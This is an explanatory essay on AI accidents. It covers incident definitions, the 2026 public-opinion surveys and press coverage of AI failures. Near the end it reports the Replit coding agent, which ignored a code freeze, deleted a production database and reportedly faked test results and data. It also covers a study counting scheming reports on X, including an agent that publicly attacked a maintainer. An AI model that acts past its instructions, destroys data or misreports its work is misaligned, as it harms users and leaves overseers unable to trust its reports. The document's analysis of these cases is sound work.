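# AI systems given jobs they cannot do: public concern and the record of AI accidents

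## What counts as an AI accident, and what the worry claims

An AI accident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to harm that nobody intended. Examples include a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian and a benefits program that accuses honest claimants of fraud. Public databases have collected such events, along with intentional harms, for about a decade. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three of those databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Many people conclude from records like this that companies and governments are giving AI systems jobs the systems cannot do, and that the damage is accumulating.

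That worry contains three claims:

1. AI systems fail at certain tasks, or fail too often for anyone to rely on them.
2. Organisations give them those tasks anyway.
3. The failures add up to systemic harm, meaning harm to an institution or a whole population that no single case would reveal.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A chatbot might be very bad at diagnosing rashes without any clinic using it. A clinic might use it and have a doctor catch every mistake. Unrelated errors might harm hundreds of patients without making medicine as an institution any worse. The claims therefore need different evidence. Tests and failure rates measured in real use can show whether systems fail. Showing that organisations deploy them regardless requires evidence of what those organisations did and what they knew at the time. Showing systemic harm requires tracing effects from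 one case to the next. Accident reports are decent evidence that deployed systems sometimes fail, but poor evidence of how often they do, and even poorer evidence that harm accumulates.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

Much of the official vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The definition covers four kinds of harm: injury to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment.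 An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses, where harm almost happened, count as hazards.

Perset and Aranda also define a serious incident, such as a death, and a disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, which is about as close as the official definitions come to covering systemic harm.

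The AI Incident Database, a public archive of news reports and documents, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. Editors record what public sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true. "Near harm" includes events that the OECD would class as hazards, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot flails until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the damage. To decide whether the AI played a part, the editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

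For example, in August 2026 the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards carried a report, *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), about a driverless taxi that narrowly avoided hitting a toddler in a crosswalk. Nobody was injured. Under the OECD's definitions, the event is a hazard. In the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, it could be an incident, because that definition includes events that only potentially cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions and found that a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act requires harm that has actually occurred, so the near-miss does not qualify.

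Whether the AI Incident Database counts a car nearly hitting a toddler as an incident depends on what prevented the collision. If a parent pulled the toddler back, the event is near harm and therefore an incident. If the car braked by itself, the event probably doesn't count, but Atherton and McGregor also write that a narrowly avoided collision may qualify, so an editor could decide either way.

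The disagreement is far from settled. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and chose a definition that includes near misses. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still listed the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as an open problem. They also raised the problem of whether to count one incident or many when the same failure recurs or one model harms many people.

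Even a single definition leaves room for judgment. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus that was letting children off. The OECD monitor's entry, *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Community Disruption and Safety Incidents in the US* (2025), bases its label on the claim that use of the system "directly led to a traffic safety violation". This wording implies that harm occurred, but breaking a traffic rule does not clearly fit any of the OECD's four kinds of harm.

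Atherton and McGregor would normally leave out a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody acts on, mistakes that stay inside testing or private drafts, and routine outages. These exclusions are sensible for an archive of harm, but they mean that an AI system can fail repeatedly without any failure counting as an incident, provided someone notices in time.

### Accident and misuse

The OECD and the AI Incident Database both include misuse as well as accidents in their definitions of an incident. Perset and Aranda count harm from "intentional or unintentional misuse", and Atherton and McGregor count both malicious use and unintended failure. Assessing the worry about incompetent machines requires separating misuse from accidents. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to deceive or injure, as when a criminal clones the voice of a victim's relative to extract money. An accident is an incident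 in which nobody intended the harm. It may still be somebody's fault, for example if a company ignores warnings about its software and the software then hurts a customer.

Misuse often involves a system that works well. If a cloned voice fools its victim, the software has done what the criminal wanted, so the case does not belong in a count of AI systems that cannot do their jobs.

Accidents need sorting too, because a system can cause unintended harm while doing its task. Allmendinger and colleagues describe changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. They class damage to the flow of information or to democratic processes as "social system harms", separate from system failures. The search engine may have ranked pages as its engineers intended. Other cases involve both misuse and a system failing at its job, as when an attacker persuades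 a customer-support chatbot to hand over someone else's account.

In aviation, the word "accident" has a different meaning, based on severity rather than intent. *Defining an "AI Incident"*, from the AI Incident Database, explains that a small cockpit fire the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but the same fire is an accident if it burns them. Intent is hard to establish from news reports. In one older set of labels in the database, covering 100 incidents, 72 are accidents, 4 had a deliberate or expected outcome, and 24 had unclear intent.

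### Whether the system works at all

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that incompetence is a problem in its own right, and that debate about AI ethics overlooks it. People ask whether a system is fair, whether it can explain its decisions or whether criminals might abuse it, but assume that it does what its makers say it does. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, check that it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely check that it picks good employees. Critics of AI can make the same assumption when they fear that a system will work too well.

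The order of the questions matters because a working product has benefits to weigh against its drawbacks. Raji and colleagues say that a product that does not work leaves little to weigh and should not be on the market. They add that functionality is often easier to measure than other ethical concerns, which makes criticism based on it harder to dismiss.

This is persuasive for a product that does nothing useful, but less so for the many systems that work most of the time. A medical tool that finds some tumours doctors miss but also raises false alarms has benefits and drawbacks that somebody still has to weigh.

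To show how AI systems fail, Raji and colleagues started with more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC Repository. They kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was presented as AI or data-driven and the reported harm came from its failure. They sorted these into four categories by what had gone wrong.

*Impossible tasks* are those that no system could do, either because the data have no real connection to what is being predicted or because adequate data do not exist. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software meant to infer criminality from a person's face. A face carries no such information, so better engineering could not have made the software work.

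*Engineering failures* arise when developers design or build a system badly, or leave out safety features. For example, Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of the historical records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, and built the formula on the rest.

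*Post-deployment failures* occur when a deployed system is used in conditions its designers did not plan for, or when people try to break it. In one year, Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which greatly raised the chance of false matches.

*Communication failures* happen between sellers and buyers. A start-up called ScaleFactor claimed to have AI that could replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand, and some customers received books full of errors.

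Only the impossible tasks are jobs that AI literally cannot do. Idaho could have used a better formula, and the Las Vegas police could have used better photographs. The communication failures concern a different part of the worry. They help explain why organisations deploy bad systems, since some buyers believed the marketing.

Raji and colleagues open by stating that deployed AI systems "often do not work". But they selected their cases because something had failed, so the collection can show how systems break but not what share of them do.

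### What "cannot do the job" depends on

Whether a system can do a job depends on how reliable it needs to be, which in turn depends on how much harm its errors do. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service, which ran English exams for foreign students in Britain, used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to sit the exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas. Experts later disputed the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%, as Raji and colleagues recount. If those figures give the share of "invalid" verdicts that were wrong, they imply between about 340 and 10,000 mistaken results. Even a 1% error rate, which would be excellent in software that labels holiday photographs, would have put hundreds of people at risk of losing their visas.

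The second thing to specify is the human benchmark, the failure rate of people doing the same task under comparable conditions. It is easy to choose one that makes the AI look good. Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as humans did. When outside researchers compared it with expert translators and gave the judges whole documents instead of isolated sentences, the software no longer matched the humans.

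The benchmark can also make the machine look better. By December 2025, Texas officials had reported 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. The Austin school district recorded thousands of such violations in a single school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. These counts don't show who drives better around school buses, because there are far more human drivers than robotaxis. Exposure is the amount of use in which a given harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm divided by exposure gives the harm rate, and only rates allow a fair comparison between a machine and a person, or between one year and the next.

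Judgments about what AI cannot do can also go out of date. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, could fail because of misspellings or trivial changes of format. That claim needs to be tested again before anyone applies it to the models of 2026. Raji and colleagues also thought that people who feared a flood of convincing AI-made content tended to overlook how limited the models were. Three years later, Wei and Heim cited a $25.6 million scam that criminals had carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. But newer models will be no better at identifying criminals from their faces, because a face does not show whether someone is a criminal.

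An announced repair does not settle the matter either. Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, and on January 12, 2026 one of its cars passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). (The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

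One way to avoid the argument over standards is to hold a company to its own. Developers of self-driving cars declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is supposed to work safely, such as certain streets or dry weather. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that Waymo was treating stopped school buses as part of that domain while its cars were handling them incorrectly. He writes that Waymo should have moved them outside the domain early in the series of incidents and tried to avoid operating near them until it had a fix. His complaint would apply even if the cars drove better than people on average, because it concerns what a company does once it knows its system is failing at a particular task.

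## What surveys show about public worry

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, regularly asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. When it surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026). The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

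Use of ChatGPT kept growing after concern levelled off. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who use it rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026, although Pew changed the wording of that question in the last year. If people became concerned mainly because they ran into AI failures themselves, concern should probably have risen too, unless the systems were improving fast enough to offset the extra use.

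These figures cover only Americans. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about it.

The level of concern also depends heavily on the question, and surveys within about three months put the concerned share of the American public at 47%, 52% and 80%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March 2026, asked how concerned people were without making them weigh concern against excitement, and 80% said very or somewhat concerned. A couple of weeks later, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 US adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked; 47% chose "concerned" and 54% chose "cautious".

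None of these questions is about how well AI performs. Someone can be concerned because AI makes mistakes, because it works well enough to take their job, or because criminals use it. Pew's 52% figure therefore does not prove that the public finds AI unreliable.

### What people are worried about

Pew came closer to an answer in June 2025 by asking people to explain their views. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 US adults, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. The researchers asked 1,515 of the people in that 57% for their main reason and sorted the answers into categories.

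The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, mostly by making people lazy or dependent. Another 17% feared losing control of AI, 11% feared that people would use it for bad purposes such as scams, 9% named job loss and 5% named safety, privacy or security. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2025), only 3% named AI mistakes, including "hallucinations", false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. Another 6% called AI unproven and said they did not trust it, so at most 9% gave either of these last two answers.

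Kennedy and colleagues report that 18% of respondents in Pew's survey named a negative effect on accurate information. Most of these answers were about deception and confusion rather than AI getting things wrong: 11% said it was hard to tell what is real, 6% said AI promotes misinformation, and 3% named mistakes.

Several of the larger worries apply only if AI works. People don't come to depend on a tool that keeps failing, and scammers need tools that work. Job loss is less clear-cut, because an employer can replace people with software that turns out to do the work badly.

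Open-ended questions understate worries that people hold but don't mention first. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2024 survey that asked 5,410 US adults about specific worries. Of these, 66% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 78% for AI being used to impersonate people, 56% for job loss and 55% for biased decisions. The question did not say where the inaccuracy came from, so some of the 66% may have been thinking of deliberate lies.

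In the same survey, 58% were highly concerned about people not understanding what AI can do. This is about as close as Pew came to asking whether people will give AI jobs it cannot do.

In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Trust in the information AI produces hardly changed over the same period, so the growing worry was probably not a reaction to mounting errors.

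Many people suspect companies of deploying AI carelessly. In February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten US adults lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and Quinnipiac University found that 76% thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. These answers show distrust, but respondents had no inside knowledge of what companies knew when deploying a system.

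### Asking about performance directly

A few surveys ask whether AI does its job well. Quinnipiac asked how much of the time people think they can trust information generated by AI, and 21% said most or almost all of the time, 49% some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Yet 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about. One Quinnipiac academic who commented on the results called this a striking contradiction. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because a source that is right some of the time can still be useful to people who check it, though the release reports no question about whether respondents do.

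Distrust of chatbots' accuracy also keeps some people from using them at all. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report that 51% of US adults never use a chatbot. Of these non-users, 45% (roughly 23% of all adults) gave distrust of accuracy as a major reason. Lack of interest (60%) and worry about personal information (54%) were cited more often. Because these people never use chatbots, their distrust can't rest on much recent experience of their own.

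The most useful question comes from McClain and colleagues, who set AI against a human benchmark. They asked whether AI "today" would do better, worse or about the same as people whose job it is to do each of eight tasks. These are the public's answers:

| Task | AI better | About the same | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a medical diagnosis | 26% | 15% | 33% | 26% |
| Drive someone somewhere | 19% | 20% | 37% | 23% |
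| Decide who gets a loan | 19% | 20% | 39% | 23% |
| Write a news story | 19% | 20% | 41% | 20% |
| Provide customer service | 19% | 19% | 47% | 16% |
| Write a song | 14% | 19% | 43% | 23% |
| Decide who gets parole | 10% | 11% | 49% | 29% |
| Make a hiring decision | 11% | 15% | 51% | 22% |

"Worse" was the most common answer for every task, but it reached a majority only for hiring. For medical diagnosis, more people thought AI would at least match a professional (41%) than thought it would do worse (33%), and for driving the two groups were about equal. Many people said they didn't know.

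McClain and colleagues put the same question to 1,013 AI experts. The gap between experts and the public was widest on driving, where AI's record offers the clearest evidence to debate: 51% of experts thought AI would do better than people who drive for a living, compared with 19% of the public. Experts were also more optimistic about customer service and loans. The two groups nearly agreed on songwriting, at 16% of experts and 14% of the public, and parole and hiring ranked low with both.

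Experts share some of the public's worries about AI. They were slightly more concerned than the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%), which is the worry closest to AI failure, and equally concerned about bias. Job loss, the worry that has grown fastest among the public, highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of experts.

The experts' answers call for some caution. Pew recruited them from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and could not weight the results to represent the field. They know about AI, but not necessarily about road safety or lending. Their views also seem to vary with where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms. Both groups answered in 2024, so their views of what AI could do "today" are two years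 old.

### Which jobs people would give to AI

Kennedy and colleagues asked how much of a role AI should have in ten areas. Most Americans would give it a big or small role in weather forecasting (74%), detecting financial crime and benefits fraud (70% each), drug development (66%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). They were split on mental health support, where 46% would allow a role and 36% none. Larger shares wanted no role for AI in choosing jurors (47%), governing the country (60%), judging whether two people could fall in love (66%) or advising people about their faith in God (73%).

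Kennedy and colleagues describe this as a split between heavy data analysis and personal matters. They did not ask people for their reasons, so the answers can't establish that people reject AI because they expect it to make errors. The pattern suggests a different reason. AI systems have failed and harmed people in both benefits fraud detection and suspect identification, yet the public accepts AI in both, although a "small role" may mean one in which a human checks the results. Religious advice, which people reject most firmly, has no agreed measure of error.

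One Quinnipiac question asked people to suppose it had been proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Even then, only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human. Wanting both is sensible, since a tool that is more accurate on average still makes mistakes, and a doctor might catch some of them. Concern about accuracy doesn't explain the 14% as easily, unless they didn't believe the premise.

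Pew tried something similar with imaginary cases in which the work was good. It found that 41% of people would feel worse about a helpful customer service exchange if they learned that the representative was a chatbot. 56% would feel less confident about what they had learned from an informative news article if they were told that AI had written it, and 49% would like a painting less if they found out that AI had made it. Worry about hidden errors could well explain the reaction to the article, but it doesn't easily explain the reaction to the painting or to the chatbot, which had dealt with the problem helpfully.

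Older surveys found similar views. IT-Online, a South African technology site, reported an early Pew finding that Americans were cautious about AI in their own medical care, though they leaned towards thinking it could reduce medical errors. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* (2023) found that about half of respondents thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants consistently, but more expected it to be worse than expected it to be better at spotting some workers' potential. People can evidently think a machine is good at one part of a job and bad at another, and a single question about "hiring" would not show this.

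People probably worry more about AI errors when the stakes are high. A March 2026 survey of 2,500 US adults by CBS News and YouGov found that people were comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks such as proofreading, but less comfortable with it diagnosing illness, doing their taxes or driving their taxi. The difference could reflect greater tolerance for mistakes that do little harm, such as a missed typo, or a wish for someone to hold responsible.

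Some of the resistance may also be softening. Pew asks whether AI will ever reach a point where people would trust it to make important decisions for them. The share answering no fell from 63% in 2024 to 54% in 2025. The share answering yes stayed at 13%, so the people who stopped answering no seem to have become unsure.

### What people report from using it

People who use chatbots are fairly happy with them. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users reported a benefit and one in ten reported harm. But people who find a chatbot useless tend to stop using it, which would make the remaining users look more satisfied.

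Users' experiences in 2024 were more mixed. McClain and colleagues found that 33% of chatbot users among the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful, while 21% found them not too helpful or not helpful at all. Among the experts, the figures were 61% and 9%. The experts may know which tasks to avoid, or they may be easier to please because they are enthusiastic about AI.

Asking users about their own productivity misses the effect on the people who receive their work. In September 2025 the Harvard Business Review published *AI-Generated Workslop Is Destroying Productivity*, an article based on a survey of workers. "Workslop" is AI output that looks finished but that others have to fix. If an employee saves an hour by having a chatbot draft a report and a colleague then spends two hours fixing it, the employee can truthfully tell Pew that AI helps her productivity, even though the firm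 has lost an hour overall.

The title still claims more than a survey of this kind can support. Workers can report receiving bad documents, but they have to guess whether AI wrote them and remember how long the repairs took. People also sent each other bad reports before chatbots existed, so the harm from AI is the increase over that baseline. To know whether productivity fell, researchers would have to compare the repair time with the time senders saved, including on drafts that needed no repair.

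### What respondents cannot see

Someone sees workslop, but many AI decisions happen out of sight, and a person whom software wrongly turns down for a loan may never learn that software was involved. Even with pictures, video and text, 53% of Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence that they could tell AI's work from a person's. When Quinnipiac asked specifically about fake video and recordings, 56% were confident that they could spot them. Neither organisation tested whether people could tell the difference.

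People often learn about AI failures from the news. The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. Public opinion of a system can fall after a widely reported failure even if the system is improving, and may not change at all if the system gets worse without attracting attention.

Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes a podcast on AI, that opinion research matters because it captures people's approval of the technology and their trust in it, which affect what policymakers prioritise. In a Quinnipiac poll, for example, 74% of Americans said the government is not doing enough to regulate AI. But the share of people who think AI drives worse than professional drivers, 37%, is not evidence of how often robotaxis crash. If the crash rate halved or doubled, that figure would change only after people heard about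 it.

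## How the press and commentators describe AI failures

News reports about AI failures tend to tell one of five stories: a machine makes a ridiculous mistake, a machine hurts somebody, a machine lies or rebels, a vendor sells something that does not work, or an employer replaces staff too soon. The last two come closest to the worry that organisations give AI jobs it cannot do.

The best-known ridiculous mistake dates from May 2024, when Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, advised people to put glue in pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, replied that many of the screenshots being shared online were fake, and that the summaries broke the company's content policies in fewer than one in seven million queries. That figure doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong, since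 an answer can be false without breaking a content policy. The pizza screenshot isn't evidence of the error rate either, because people shared it for being funny and rarely share dull mistakes.

Stories about an injured person often start with a legal claim. A lawsuit gives reporters a victim and a document to quote, but the document is one side's account. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database carried a Reuters report on claims that a student had used an AI chatbot on a school laptop to plan a suicide attempt. Reuters and the database's editors presented this as an allegation. Automated classification can be less careful. When parents from eight US states sued Google over its Gemini tools in schools, the OECD's automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* labelled the case an AI incident, partly because it was "a concrete legal claim of harm".

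Press reports can also exaggerate what a vendor did wrong. Builder.ai, a London start-up that sold AI-assisted app development, collapsed in May 2025, and many outlets repeated a claim that its AI was really 700 engineers in India. Former engineers told Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, that this was false. The company openly employed human developers and had built a real code-writing tool. Bloomberg had reported that Builder.ai inflated its sales, which is a serious accusation but has little to do with whether the software worked.

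Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a clearer case of an employer cutting jobs too soon. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

### What studies of the coverage have found

Two studies of the AI Incident Database give a broader picture than single examples. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student project at George Washington University, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) analysed the database's reports from 1996 to 2024. They used a language model to turn each report into a list of numbers, so that reports with similar wording got similar numbers. They then used software to assign topics, grouped reports with similar numbers and plotted the results on a two-dimensional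 map.

In 2015 and 2016, the main topic of news stories about AI failures was racism and sexism in search algorithms, though robots and self-driving cars were also prominent. By 2019, systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, had replaced robot mishaps. Reports about ChatGPT, deepfakes and image generators surged in 2023. Stories about self-driving cars formed a clear cluster in every period.

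Chen and colleagues named the axes of their map ("physical" against "digital", "targeted" against "broad") after looking at where the reports fell. Their work has not been peer-reviewed. Each point on the map is a news report, so one crash covered by fifty outlets looks as big as fifty separate failures with one report each. Coverage is very uneven. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers 962 incidents with 4,743 reports between them, and the number of reports per incident ranges from 1 to 58.

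Richards and colleagues studied who is harmed by AI incidents and who takes responsibility. Two of them tagged every incident by the groups harmed, such as users, employees or the general public, and checked each other's labels. They then examined the 48 incidents that a developer, a deployer or another party had publicly acknowledged. Incidents did not reliably draw a response even when it was clear who was responsible. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few formal responses or none, while deepfakes by unknown people prompted the strongest demands for legislation. There was also tentative evidence that organisations got more substantial responses than individual users did. The amount of attention a failure receives is therefore a poor guide to how badly the system performed.

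Coverage has also shifted towards misuse. An MIT tracker uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of reported incidents that the model attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share involving fraud and scams rose. Systems that generate video, voices or images grew to account for about half of all reported incidents. The number of capability or robustness failures may not have fallen, because an increase in deepfake scams reduces the share of every other kind of incident.

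The same arithmetic applies to a December 2026 statement on the front page of the OECD's monitor that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had "gone down as a share of all AI news". These can both be true. If incidents in the news rise from 100 to 150 while all AI events in the news rise from 1,000 to 3,000, the incident share halves from 10% to 5%. The statement is useful for correcting the impression that AI news is mostly about disasters, but it can't show that AI has become safer. The denominator includes product launches, funding rounds and speeches, so it doesn't measure how much AI is used. The monitor's count of incidents and hazards also includes some statements about AI, such as Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction, which a December 2026 entry classes as an AI hazard.

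The OECD has scored the tone of AI news articles by running a program called VADER on only the first five sentences of each article. VADER looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms and applies a few rules, so it has trouble distinguishing an article about AI committing fraud from one about AI catching it.

### Doctorow on bosses, Marcus on reliability

In his speech *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow argued that AI can't do your job, but an AI salesman can persuade your boss to fire you and replace you with an AI that can't do it. In his account, this happens because technology companies need investors to believe they will keep growing, and the promise of replacing wages is large enough to sustain that belief.

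Doctorow's main example is radiology. A hospital could buy software that gives its radiologists a second opinion, and have them look again whenever its result differs from theirs. This would probably catch more tumours, but it would cost the hospital more. He thinks vendors are instead selling a way to fire most of the radiologists and have the rest approve the software's results too fast to check them properly. Those who remain then take the blame for the software's mistakes. Doctorow calls such a worker a "reverse centaur", a person who assists a machine instead of the other way round.

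The best reply to Doctorow is that an employer can cut jobs without finding an AI that can do any whole job. If software handles the easy half of a call centre's enquiries, the centre needs fewer people for the rest. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. Many commentators took this as proof of Doctorow's point. But Klarna kept the chatbot, and late in 2025 it said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 agents. These are the company's own figures, and the chatbot may close a chat without solving the customer's problem. Even so, Klarna's decision to keep it suggests that it was of some use.

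I think the main issue in the dispute is who suffers from the errors. A shop that replaces its staff with a bad chatbot loses customers, which gives it a reason to undo the change. A benefits agency's claimants have nowhere else to go, so a bad system can stay in use there for years. Doctorow's argument is much stronger for the agency than for the shop.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the methods behind today's AI, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that deep learning works well when rough results will do and the stakes are low. Deep learning trains large neural networks to pick up statistical patterns in data, so these systems handle cases that resemble their training data but can go badly wrong on unusual ones, which a driverless car will eventually meet on the road. Marcus thinks that more data and computing power won't fix this, and that reliable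 AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit rules and models of the world.

He has often supported the argument with examples. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker was dead.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022) that newer and larger models kept getting Marcus's old examples right, and that this would probably continue. Marcus answered that fixing particular examples doesn't show that a system understands the world, because new examples keep turning up. Whoever is right, someone deciding whether to give a system a job needs to know how often it fails on the cases that come up in that job, and a list of blunders, repaired or not, doesn't provide that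 rate. It also matters how quickly and easily someone can check the work. A programmer can run a program against a set of tests, whereas a doctor may not learn for months that a diagnosis was wrong.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent several days building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes code and runs commands itself. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the production database, which held the live data the app depended on, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

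Lemkin posted about the incident on X as it happened. When he asked the agent what had happened, it replied that it had panicked after seeing empty query results and had violated his explicit instructions. It also said he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. By his account, the agent had earlier covered up bugs with fake data and false test results, and had filled a database with 4,000 made-up people.

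Business Insider reported in its headline that the agent had wiped a company's "code base" and lied about it, although it had wiped a database. Tom's Hardware wrote that the platform had gone "rogue". Readers of either headline could easily have missed that Lemkin got his data back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He explained that the product's design had allowed an agent working on the development version of the app to delete data from the production version. Replit began separating the two databases automatically, pointed to its one-click restore, and promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code. The code freeze had been an instruction in a chat window, which the software did not enforce.

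Lying means stating something you believe is false in order to deceive. The available evidence doesn't show that the agent's wrong advice about restoring the data was a lie, because the agent may simply have generated a plausible falsehood about how Replit worked. Its confession doesn't show this either, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write an explanation that fits the conversation, and "I panicked" is what a person might write. The invented test results are stronger evidence, since the agent was reporting on its own work, but they still don't establish that it intended to deceive.

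The word "lied" conveys that the agent gave a false report, which "malfunctioned" would not. Most broken tools are visibly broken, but when a tool reports success after failing, users can't catch the failure by simply asking it. Lemkin's complaint was largely about this, and it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work, whatever was going on inside it. But calling it a lie also puts the blame on the agent. Replit had built a product in which one bad command could erase a customer's live data, and an ordinary bug could have done the same damage without any deception.

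### Counting machines that lie

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) cite the Replit case in *Scheming in the wild* as an example of a serious incident that first came to light on X. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 the Guardian reported the observatory's latest figures, and other outlets soon repeated them.

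According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double June's number. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) put the total for the year so far at more than 1,600. PhoneArena wrote that "UK regulators" were calling for emergency measures, but the observatory is not a regulator, and The News International reported a call for AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents.

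Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting scheming or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. Between October 2025 and March 2026 this produced 3,391,950 posts. They used a cheap language model to discard about 95% of these as irrelevant, then a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, to score the remaining 183,420 out of nine for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least five and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

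Of those incidents, 516 scored exactly five. A five means the post contains a transcript or screenshot and scheming seems likelier than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. One incident scored eight and none scored nine. In the incident that scored eight, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, by name after he rejected its proposed code change.

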